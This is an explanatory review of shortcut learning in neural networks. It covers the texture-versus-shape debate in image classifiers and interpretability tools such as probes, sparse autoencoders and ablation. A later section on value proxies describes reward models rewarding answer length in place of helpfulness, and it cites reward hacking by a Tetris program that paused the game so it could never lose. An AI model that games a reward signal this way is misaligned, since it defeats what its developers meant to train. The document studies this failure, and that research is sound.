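# Texture, shape and other shortcut features in neural networks: what internal analysis detects, and whether it can detect proxies for values

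## Shortcut features and the tools for looking inside a network

A shortcut feature is something a neural network learns to detect because that feature predicted the right answer in training, even though it is not the concept the designers intended. A network meant to recognise cows may learn to detect grass, since most photographs of cows include grass. Such a network will label ordinary cow pictures correctly but fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases of this kind from networks that classify photographs, read chest X-rays, analyse arguments and rank job applicants.

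The same failure can occur when the intended concept is a value. Developers train language models to be helpful and harmless largely by using examples and human ratings, in which many superficial properties correlate with good answers. A network's outputs often don't reveal a shortcut, so researchers also study the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They still disagree about how much they can learn this way, even for cues as easy to check as texture and shape.

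### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier passes this grid through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of classifier, each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and the full list of activations for one image is the layer's representation of that image. The last layer produces a score for each category, and the classifier labels the image with the highest-scoring category.

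Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the error on a set of labelled images. The designers choose the images, the labels and the architecture, but they do not choose what the numbers in the middle layers stand for.

For most of the past decade the standard architecture was the convolutional network. Its layers consist of small filters that each cover a few neighbouring pixels. Each filter slides across the whole image, so one tuned to vertical edges responds to them wherever they occur. Later layers combine the results over increasingly large areas. In the usual account, early layers detect edges, middle layers assemble them into parts such as wheels, and late layers recognise whole objects such as cars. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called this account the shape hypothesis and contrasted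 it with a rival hypothesis that local surface pattern influences these networks' classifications more than overall form does.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The network also includes one extra vector, the classification token, in the sequence. In the attention layers, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, wherever in the image they come from. After the last layer, a small classifier predicts the label from the classification token alone.

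Every layer of a convolutional network is therefore built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer has far fewer built-in assumptions and must learn most spatial relations from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, it matched or outperformed them. Such assumptions also affect which shortcuts a network can take.

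### What makes a feature a shortcut

A cue is a property of the input, such as an animal's outline or the pattern of its fur, while a feature is a learned pattern in the network's activations that responds to some cue.

To illustrate shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the objects moved to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The network connected every pixel to every unit. A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because sliding the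 same filters over the whole image discards most information about where things are.

Their definition classifies features by which images they work on. An overfitting feature works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut feature works on both but fails when the images change in some systematic way. An intended feature still works after that change. "Intended" means intended by the designers, so the same feature can be a shortcut in one product and the correct solution in another. For example, surface texture is a poor way to recognise a cat but a good way to recognise corduroy. Examining a network's activations therefore cannot, by itself, establish that a feature is a shortcut, because that also depends on what the network was supposed to learn.

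The literature has several names for the same problem. "Spurious correlation" refers to the link between cue and label in the data. "Clever Hans effect" is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums; the usual modern example is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities using these terms share a goal but mostly cite their own members. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms, though "spurious" tends to place the fault in a badly built dataset and "shortcut" in a cue that networks pick up easily.

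### Why training produces shortcuts

If every cat in the training set has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, a rule based on outline and a rule based on fur make the same predictions for all of them, and the labels don't favour either rule. Which one the network learns depends on other factors, including its architecture, its starting weights and the way training adjusts them.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) created images that could combine any of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two convolutional networks on sets where two of these cues matched perfectly, such as one where every triangle was red. After training, one cue in the pair was always much easier to read from the upper layers than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The ranking was the same in untrained networks with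 random weights, so it could have been predicted before training.

That experiment measured what the networks represented, and another by the same two researchers measured what a network used. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. One half contained an easy cue, which a single layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard cue, which needs several layers. The hard cue matched the label 90 percent of the time. Even when the easy cue matched the label only 80 percent of the time, the network relied more on the easy cue.

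*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an extreme case from a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 always paired with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to get every answer right. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph had no effect. Larger networks, ensembles and several standard remedies did not change this.

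Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity, the share of examples in which it points to the correct label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data in which they could set each independently, for instance by amplifying one signal relative to the other. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units biased the network towards the more available cue, and additional layers increased the bias. They also derived, with some approximations, that wide two-layer networks are always biased towards the more available of two equally predictive cues. In another experiment, each image showed a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label. The network relied too much on the larger object, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

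This suggests that networks often rely on fur and backgrounds in photographs because these cover many pixels. In pictures of birds against land or water, the same team shrank the background or removed its colour, and either change raised accuracy where the background pointed to the wrong bird. But texture is not always the easier cue, and in Hermann and Lampinen's drawings networks relied more on shape. Claims about which features networks rely on apply to particular kinds of image and particular architectures, and need checking when either changes.

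Calling a cue "available" also risks circularity, since the label can always be applied after a network has come to rely on the cue. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing measures of simplicity: how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs, how low the cue's spatial frequency is (how gradually it varies across the image), and how well a linear readout recovers the cue before training. The last measure, from Hermann and Lampinen, has the advantage that it can be taken in advance, so predictions based on it can turn out to be wrong. Spatial frequency does explain some cases outside toy settings. In tasks that depend on texture, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks rely on a few coarse, slowly varying cues even though many finer ones predict better.

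Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs

L + N × e

bits, where L is the length of the rule itself, N the number of training examples, and e the extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With little data L dominates and the simple rule wins. With more data the second term grows, and a complicated rule that predicts better eventually pays for itself. To take invented numbers, if the shape rule is 1,000 bits longer than the colour rule but saves a tenth of a bit per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples. In a test with coloured handwritten digits, where the experimenters controlled how well colour and shape each predicted the label, trained networks moved from one cue to the other in the order the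 theory gives.

If both cues predict the training labels equally well, e is the same for both, so the formula's second term never separates them and the simpler rule wins at every N. Adding photographs therefore helps only if they break the correlation. It also follows from the formula, as Marty and colleagues point out, that with enough data a network may move past the robust rule to an even more complicated one that also exploits quirks of the particular sources its images came from, and that rule can fail on a new source.

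### Why an ordinary test does not reveal it

Developers usually split one collection of examples at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest. If 95 percent of the cows in the collection stand on grass, about 95 percent of the cows in the test set do too, and a network that detects only grass will find nearly all of them. Testing this way can catch a network that has memorised individual images, but not one that relies on a correlation found throughout the collection.

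Delzer and Bender note that the validation set, which developers use to choose among candidate models and settings, generally contains the same correlation, so a model that depends on the shortcut looks good throughout selection, before the final test. When they imitated the conditions of medical imaging, with little data and a very strong correlation, the validation set held so few exceptions to the correlation that it was unreliable even for choosing a method to remove the shortcut.

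A test on systematically different images can expose the shortcut, as moving the stars and moons did, but someone has to suspect the cue before they can design the test. Looking inside the network is appealing in large part because it might reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

### Four tools

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a few basic operations that most inspection methods build on. Below, h is the list of activations that a layer computes for one input.

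A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on those activations while the network itself stays frozen. It computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, g turns the result into a prediction, and ŷ is the guess about some chosen property, such as whether the animal in the picture has a cat's outline. High accuracy means that the information is present in the layer in an easily readable form. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe may work the answer out for itself. As a further check they train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

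A **direction** is a vector in activation space along which a concept varies. Projecting an activation vector h onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. A probe's weights give one such vector. Another is the average activation for images that show the concept minus the average for images that don't. The hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions has a good deal of support and some known exceptions. Single units are often a worse guide to which concepts are present, since one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

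Probes and averages both require a researcher to name the concept first. A **sparse autoencoder** does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original from them:

z = σ(Eh + c)  (encoder)

ĥ = Dz  (decoder)

Here z lists how active each dictionary feature is, and σ is a nonlinear function that can set entries to zero. E, c and D are learned, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises many active features, and λ sets the balance. A researcher then names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The dictionary may split one concept across several features or merge two concepts into one feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) warns that a feature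 may not affect what the network does, even if reconstruction is good and the feature is easy to name.

**Ablation** addresses that last question by removing something and watching the output. To remove a direction w, one subtracts from h the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The rest of the network then runs on h′. If its performance drops, the removed information mattered, provided the operation did not also damage something else. If performance does not change, the information may still have mattered, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route.

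These tools can show that a layer encodes a feature, meaning that the feature can be read out of the layer's activations. They can also show that the network relies on the feature, meaning that changing it with all else held fixed changes the output. A network can encode a feature without relying on it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, for some classifiers, a property can be recovered perfectly from the representation even though setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. This happens if a later layer gives the relevant activation a weight of zero.

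### A worked example with two numbers

Take a network whose last representation consists of two numbers. The first, s, reports shape: +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's. The second, t, reports texture in the same way, +1 for cat fur and −1 for elephant skin. The output is

0.2s + 1.0t

and the network answers "cat" if the result is positive and "elephant" if it is negative.

| Input | s | t | Score | Answer |
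|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | +1 | +1 | +1.2 | cat |
| Ordinary elephant | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | elephant |
| Cat with elephant skin | +1 | −1 | −0.8 | elephant |
| Elephant with cat fur | −1 | +1 | +0.8 | cat |
| Cat, texture set to zero | +1 | 0 | +0.2 | cat |
| Elephant, texture set to zero | −1 | 0 | −0.2 | elephant |

On ordinary photographs the network makes no mistakes, so an ordinary test finds nothing wrong. Now let three researchers examine it.

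The first researcher trains a linear probe for shape. The probe only has to copy s, and it is right every time. Its training images must include some where shape and texture disagree, because s and t are always equal on ordinary photographs, and a probe trained only on those could score perfectly by reading texture. The researcher reports that the network represents shape flawlessly.

The second researcher uses a cue-conflict test, in which shape and texture indicate different answers. For a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, like those Geirhos and colleagues made for their 2018 experiments, the network gives a score of −0.8, which means "elephant". It classifies an elephant with a cat's fur as "cat". Every answer matches the texture, so the researcher concludes that the network ignores shape.

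The third runs a suppression test, which weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy drops. With texture at zero, the cat scores +0.2 and the elephant −0.2. Both answers are still correct, so accuracy has not dropped, and on this evidence the network can classify the images without texture.

All three results are correct. The probe shows that the network encodes shape. The cue-conflict test shows which cue outweighs the other when they disagree, and it would give the same result whether the weight on shape were 0.2 or 0.9. The suppression test shows that the remaining cue is enough when nothing opposes it. The weights give a fuller account. Flipping shape moves the score by 0.4 and flipping texture moves it by 2.0, so the network relies on both cues, but five times as much on texture.

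Ablating shape is just as easy to misread. Removing s lowers an ordinary cat's score from +1.2 to +1.0 and changes no answers. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the network doesn't use shape, but it does, and the answers stay the same because texture alone is enough to produce them. If the weight on shape were zero instead of 0.2, the probe would still detect shape perfectly even though the network didn't use it.

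In tests of real networks, no one can set the texture in a photograph to exactly zero. Blurring or scrambling it leaves some behind and changes other features too. With a margin of only 0.2, a modest change would flip many answers, so the measured loss depends on how much the experimenter alters the image.

### When the intended concept is a value

A proxy feature is a shortcut feature that stands in for a value or a norm. A simple example is length standing in for helpfulness. Developers often collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which is more helpful, and train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people chose. They then use those scores to train another model. If the more helpful answer in the collected pairs is usually also the longer one, length predicts people's choices, and it is much easier to extract from a text than helpfulness. A reward model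 that learned length would agree with most of the human choices in a held-out set, but it would also give a high score to a long answer that never gets to the point.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues counted length among the superficial cues that language models exploit. They also treated reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, citing a program trained to play Tetris that paused the game so that it could never lose.

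The two-number example carries over directly, with helpfulness in place of shape and length in place of texture. A cue-conflict test would need short answers that help and long ones that do not. Length is easy to measure, but helpfulness is harder to check than the cat's outline, which anyone can confirm at a glance. Sorting answers by helpfulness takes the same sort of human judgement that produced the training labels. If the judges tend to favour longer answers, the test will contain the same correlation it was meant to break.

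## Behavioural tests of texture and shape

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether convolutional networks rely on shape or texture, although the two cues should be easy to separate, since anyone can check whether a picture has a cat's outline. In 2025 one group denied that the networks are biased towards texture, and in 2026 another researcher replied that the bias is built into the networks' architecture. Both sides use behavioural tests, in which an experimenter alters the picture and records the network's answer without examining its activations.

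### Pictures with two right answers

Geirhos and colleagues began their 2018 study by removing cues from 160 photographs of objects, turning them into black silhouettes and line drawings. They showed these to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The networks recognised far fewer silhouettes than the people did, and the gap was wider for line drawings. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing simply because that kind of image is unfamiliar.

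They therefore made pictures that look more like photographs but contain evidence for two categories. Their method, style transfer, adjusts a new image until its layout matches one source picture and its small-scale statistics match another. They used 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures to produce 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bottle and truck. The texture for an animal was a patch of its skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was often many of the same object, such as bottles, side by side. All four networks classified every source picture correctly.

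Ten people saw each conflict image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue. (The whole study comprised nine experiments, with 97 observers and 48,560 trials.) The score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. The score ignores all other answers, and the team left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

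People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that most later studies also use, had a shape bias of 22.1 percent. The other three networks scored 17.2, 31.2 and 42.9 percent. In a control experiment, ten more people were told to ignore the shape and answer by texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

The formula leaves out answers that matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that 11.7 percent of their own ResNet-50's answers matched the shape and 48.4 percent matched the texture. That gives a shape bias of 19.5 percent, but the figure excludes the 40 percent of answers that matched neither.

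### Changing the training images

If texture predicts the labels in ImageNet, removing that correlation should change what a network learns. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. This kept the outlines of objects but replaced their textures. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 percent. The team used different style-transfer techniques for the training and test images, so the network had not simply become used to the artefacts of one technique.

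They also used BagNets to check whether the repainting removed the local cues. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 in which each unit takes input from only a small square of the image, so the network can't use the spatial relation between distant parts. The figures below give the percentage of test images for which the correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels, with training and testing on the same kind of image.

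| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0 | 10.0 |

A network can thus do well on ordinary ImageNet using patches nine pixels wide, which explains why training on it does so little to make networks learn outlines. Repainting the images removed most of the usefulness of small patches, but the BagNet with 33-pixel squares still classified nearly half of the stylized images correctly.

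Hermann and colleagues asked whether less drastic changes would have a similar effect. They first trained networks directly on conflict images, using either the shape or the texture as the label. In the most controlled version, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, which shows that convolution did not prevent them from classifying by shape.

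The researchers next looked at standard training practice. Developers usually show a network random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8 percent of it. A crop that small often contains fur and seldom contains an outline. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, and three other architectures moved in the same direction. The team then returned to random crops and added changes one after another, each row of this table including those above it (all figures are percentages):

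| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64 percent | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + distortions applied more often | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
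| + longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

A network's shape bias can rise merely because the network gets worse at classifying by texture, so the second and third columns matter. In this experiment, matches with shape more than tripled while matches with texture halved. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose from 22.4 to 30.5 percent.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar outlines and different coats, so a network that relies less on coats will probably confuse some of them. For those breeds, texture is arguably an intended feature.

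Changing the architecture had much smaller effects in these experiments, although networks with better ImageNet accuracy generally had somewhat less texture bias. After standard training, every architecture still gave mostly texture answers, even where the researchers could decode shape from the hidden layers. The training objective can have a larger effect than these researchers found. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves, with or without the labels, favour shape much more, though this varies widely between object categories.

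### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained on stylized images classified images with noise, altered contrast and most other distortions more accurately than the ordinary network did, though not blurred images. They attributed this to its use of shape, which stays fairly stable when rain or noise disrupts texture. Many researchers later tried to increase shape bias for that reason.

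A table in the paper's appendix makes it doubtful that shape bias protects networks against image corruption. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, where lower scores are better, the ordinary network scored 76.7 and the one trained only on stylized images scored 77.3. Training on both ordinary and stylized images lowered the score to 69.3. If shape bias protected networks, training only on stylized images should have lowered the score too.

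Later work has not found that shape bias itself causes robustness. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, compared 43 classifiers and found that a higher shape bias does not always come with greater robustness. This extends an earlier result by Mummadi and colleagues for convolutional networks. For example, of two convolutional networks in the 2025 study, RegNetY had a higher shape bias on the conflict images than ConvNeXt-L (46 percent against 35) but kept less of its accuracy on distorted images (71 percent against 78).

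A different measure predicted robustness better. Heinert and colleagues made a shape version of each picture by a long process of smoothing that spreads colour along edges and hardly at all across them. For the texture version they divided the picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same picture. They then computed

R = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2 Q_O)

where Q_S, Q_T and Q_O are a network's accuracies on the shape versions, the texture versions and the originals. R is high for a network that can manage with either cue alone. This suggests that robustness comes from having more than one usable cue, which would also explain why training on both ordinary and stylized images worked and training on stylized images alone did not.

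### The case against texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the 2018 conflict experiment:

- Style transfer carries over colours and fragments of contour along with the surface pattern. A "texture" made from a crowd of bottles contains the outlines of bottles.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up much more of the picture than the shape does.
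- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

The background problem has the most evidence. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, whited out the background of the original conflict images and gave them to a standard ResNet-50. Its shape bias rose from 21.4 to 66.3 percent, while the share of its answers that matched either shape or texture hardly changed. Shrinking the object to half its size as well raised the shape bias to 87.7 percent. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that the shape bias of every model tested rose as the background faded. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background raises an ordinary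 network's shape bias about as much as training on stylized images does.

A white background also gives the object a crisp edge, so some of the increase may come from a clearer shape rather than less texture. Either way, the score of 22 percent must depend on the images as well as the network. In a 2018 control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues also found a weaker texture bias when they filled the silhouettes of objects with textures on a plain white background, but they considered those images harder to interpret.

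Wolff and Wolff also trained a small convolutional network on artificial images that combined two of ten features, drawn from simple shapes, textures and colours. When two features disagreed, the network generally followed the one that covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes reversed the preference, and when the sizes were equal there was no general preference for shape, texture or colour.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

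Burgert and colleagues propose replacing conflict tests with suppression tests, which measure the share of its original accuracy that a network keeps when a feature is suppressed. They altered 800 photographs from the same 16 categories in four ways. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. They used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey.

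Twenty people took the same test. They chose from written category names instead of icons and could click "not clear" if they recognised nothing. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each treatment.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
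| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy on images with reduced texture and 28 percent on images with scrambled parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. With a modern training recipe, including stronger augmentation, the same architecture did about as well as a vision transformer. CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with their captions, had the results closest to people's.

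They then trained ResNet-50 from scratch on other kinds of image. Medical classifiers lost most when colour was removed, and classifiers of satellite and aerial photographs were the most sensitive to a loss of texture. Since the architecture was the same throughout, this is good evidence that the data strongly influence which cues a network relies on.

The headline comparison between 80 and 28 percent is weaker because the treatments probably differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained after each treatment, on scales where the unaltered picture scores 1. Bilateral filtering left texture at 0.52 and shape at 0.80, while 6-by-6 shuffling left texture at 1.00 and shape at 0.18. Filtering therefore removed about half of the texture, and shuffling removed over four-fifths of the shape. The two scales have no common unit, so the strengths of the treatments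 can't be compared exactly. The researchers acknowledge that their filter leaves some texture and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

Heinert and colleagues' results show how much the choice of treatment matters. Their ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, classified 99 percent of the original pictures correctly, 85 percent when they replaced the cells with random pieces, and only 33 percent when smoothing removed the texture. Burgert and colleagues found the reverse. The size of the pieces can't explain the difference, because Heinert's cells cover a thirty-second of the picture on average and Burgert's a thirty-sixth. But Heinert's smoothing ran for more than 16,000 steps and was probably much harsher than a bilateral filter, and the two networks may have been trained differently. Until someone runs both sets of treatments on one network, a suppression score is best read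 as describing a network and a particular treatment together.

### How both results can hold

The two-number network from the previous section, with output 0.2s + 1.0t, gives both kinds of result. Its answer follows texture when the cues conflict, but it still classifies correctly when texture is set to zero. A bilateral filter that left half the texture would lower the score less than removing texture entirely, giving an ordinary cat +0.7.

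Geirhos and colleagues were therefore justified in concluding that texture outweighed shape in their pictures. The size of the score is less informative, because it depends on how much of each cue a picture contains. Suppose that, for the cat with an elephant's skin, masking the background cuts the texture from −1 to −0.15. The score becomes 0.2 − 0.15 = +0.05 and the answer changes to "cat", although the weights are unchanged. Wolff and Wolff's result is of this kind.

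A network may rely on texture even if removing texture hardly lowers its accuracy. In the same example, removing texture does not lower accuracy, although texture has five times the weight of shape. Knowing which cues a network can do without is useful, since texture and shape do not conflict in most photographs, but it does not show which cues the network relies on.

One of the 2025 results does not fit the example. Removing s leaves an ordinary cat at +1.0, so shuffling the pieces should not reduce accuracy, but ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy. The simplest fix is to let t stand for all small-scale patterns, including eyes, ears and paws as well as fur. Style transfer replaces all of these with the other category's patterns, a bilateral filter leaves most of them recognisable, and a 6-by-6 grid cuts through them. A real classifier also chooses among many categories,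 so if the evidence for "cat" weakens, a third category can score higher.

On this reading, much of the dispute is about whether to call a pattern the size of an ear "texture" or "local shape". Burgert and colleagues themselves suggest that the 2018 result may have reflected reliance on local shape. The two sides still disagree about fine surface detail, which their experiments have not isolated well. In both sets of results, networks differ from people. In the suppression test, ResNet-50 with basic training lost more accuracy than the human observers under every treatment.

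### The replies of 2026

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) rejects the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues. Kayyam criticises the 2018 images for their textured backgrounds and the 2025 suppression test for the cues it leaves behind. Kayyam runs both kinds of test on much simpler pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels. Each training picture shows either a striped square or a dotted circle, at a random size and position, so texture or shape alone is enough to classify every one correctly. The test pictures show the two cues paired as in training, the two cues swapped, texture alone across the whole picture, or shape alone.

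All the networks were almost perfectly accurate when texture and shape agreed. When Kayyam swapped the cues, the networks' answers followed the texture. Accuracy was also higher with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two kinds of test agreed. The paper, *Position*, adds in its abstract that apparent evidence of shape bias usually comes from sensitivity to local fragments of contour. Kayyam concludes that texture bias comes from the architecture and that more data or augmentation will not remove it.

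The experiment shows that a conflict test and a suppression test can agree when the experimenter controls the stimuli, but it gives much less support to the claim about architecture. Kayyam tested a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a plain network with no built-in assumptions about space, and texture alone gave the better accuracy in all three. Since networks without convolution also favoured texture, convolution can't be the whole cause. The pictures could also explain the result. At 28 by 28 pixels, a small circle and a small square differ by a few pixels at the corners, while stripes or dots fill the object, so from Wolff and Wolff's pixel counts we would expect almost any network to prefer texture. In the drawings that Hermann and Lampinen used, convolutional networks relied more on shape.

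Kayyam's better evidence is a fourth network, a convolutional one modified so that few units are active at once. It gave more answers based on shape, with no change to the data or the training objective, so architecture has some influence. But Kayyam reports that the improvement disappeared on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, and other researchers have raised ResNet-50's shape bias from about 20 percent to 62 or 81 percent by changing only its training images. Kayyam argues that such training changes the behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the images change. These behavioural tests cannot settle that claim, because it is about what happens inside the network.

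In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the shape bias score for hiding how often a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures right has a shape bias of 80 percent, the same as one that gets 80 and 20 percent right. When they let convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet labels instead of a short list, the average network matched the shape in 4 percent of the 2018 conflict images and the texture in 21 percent. People also had trouble naming the cues in those images, reaching 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

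The team found several results that are hard to take at face value. Adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to tiny malicious changes in the input, raised the conflict score more than methods designed to encourage the use of shape. Storing a network's numbers at progressively lower precision, which damages its vision overall, also raised its apparent preference for shape. The score's relationship to accuracy reversed depending on the comparison. Among differently trained copies of one architecture, the more accurate ones lean towards texture, but among different architectures trained the same way, the more accurate ones lean towards shape.

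Kim and colleagues replace the conflict images with separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures. They chose ten categories that people identify mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people identify mainly by texture, such as brain coral. For each cue they compute

sensitivity = average of 1 / r

where r is the rank of the correct label in the network's full list of guesses. A correct first guess counts 1, a second guess 1/2 and a hundredth guess 1/100. They report the two sensitivities separately and also as a ratio. On this test ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, close to even, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. Adversarial training no longer appears to increase the use of either cue, and the networks with the best ImageNet accuracy tend to be good at both.

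Reporting the two sensitivities is a clear improvement, and there is little reason to publish a shape bias without them. The figure of 0.49 could rise or fall with a different choice of categories, because it compares how well a network recognises hourglasses by shape with how well it recognises coral by texture. No picture contains both cues, so the test measures which cues a network can use but not which it would follow if they conflicted. The team validated the new test partly by checking that training methods expected to promote shape raised the shape score, which assumes that those methods work as intended.

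Together, the experiments rule out a texture bias that is fixed across all convolutional networks and all kinds of image. They are consistent with a narrower version of the 2018 finding, that a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training gives more weight to small-scale patterns, and less to the overall outline, than people do.

### Vision-language models

Many current vision systems are vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model so that users can ask questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the 2018 conflict images to a range of these models and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. Shape bias averaged 61.6 percent and ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent, compared with 22 percent for ResNet-50 and 96 percent for humans. Asking for a short caption instead gave similar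 results.

Prompts that asked for the shape or the texture could move one model's score between 49 and 72 percent with little loss of accuracy, so both cues must have been available to the language model. Texture prompts often worked better than shape prompts.

These models' preference for shape seems to come mostly from their image encoders. Gavrikov and colleagues emphasise the effect of adding language, but when they compared eleven models with the models' own encoders, shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below the encoder's to 7.4 above it, and in seven cases the difference was not statistically significant. CLIP, a common choice of encoder, scores about 60 percent by itself. Captions may still matter earlier, when the encoder is trained. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard encoders favour texture on a new set of conflict images and that guidance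 from language during training shifts them markedly towards shape. Encoders can also learn to prefer shape without captions. DINOv2, a family of large encoders trained on images alone, does so on the test by Kim and colleagues.

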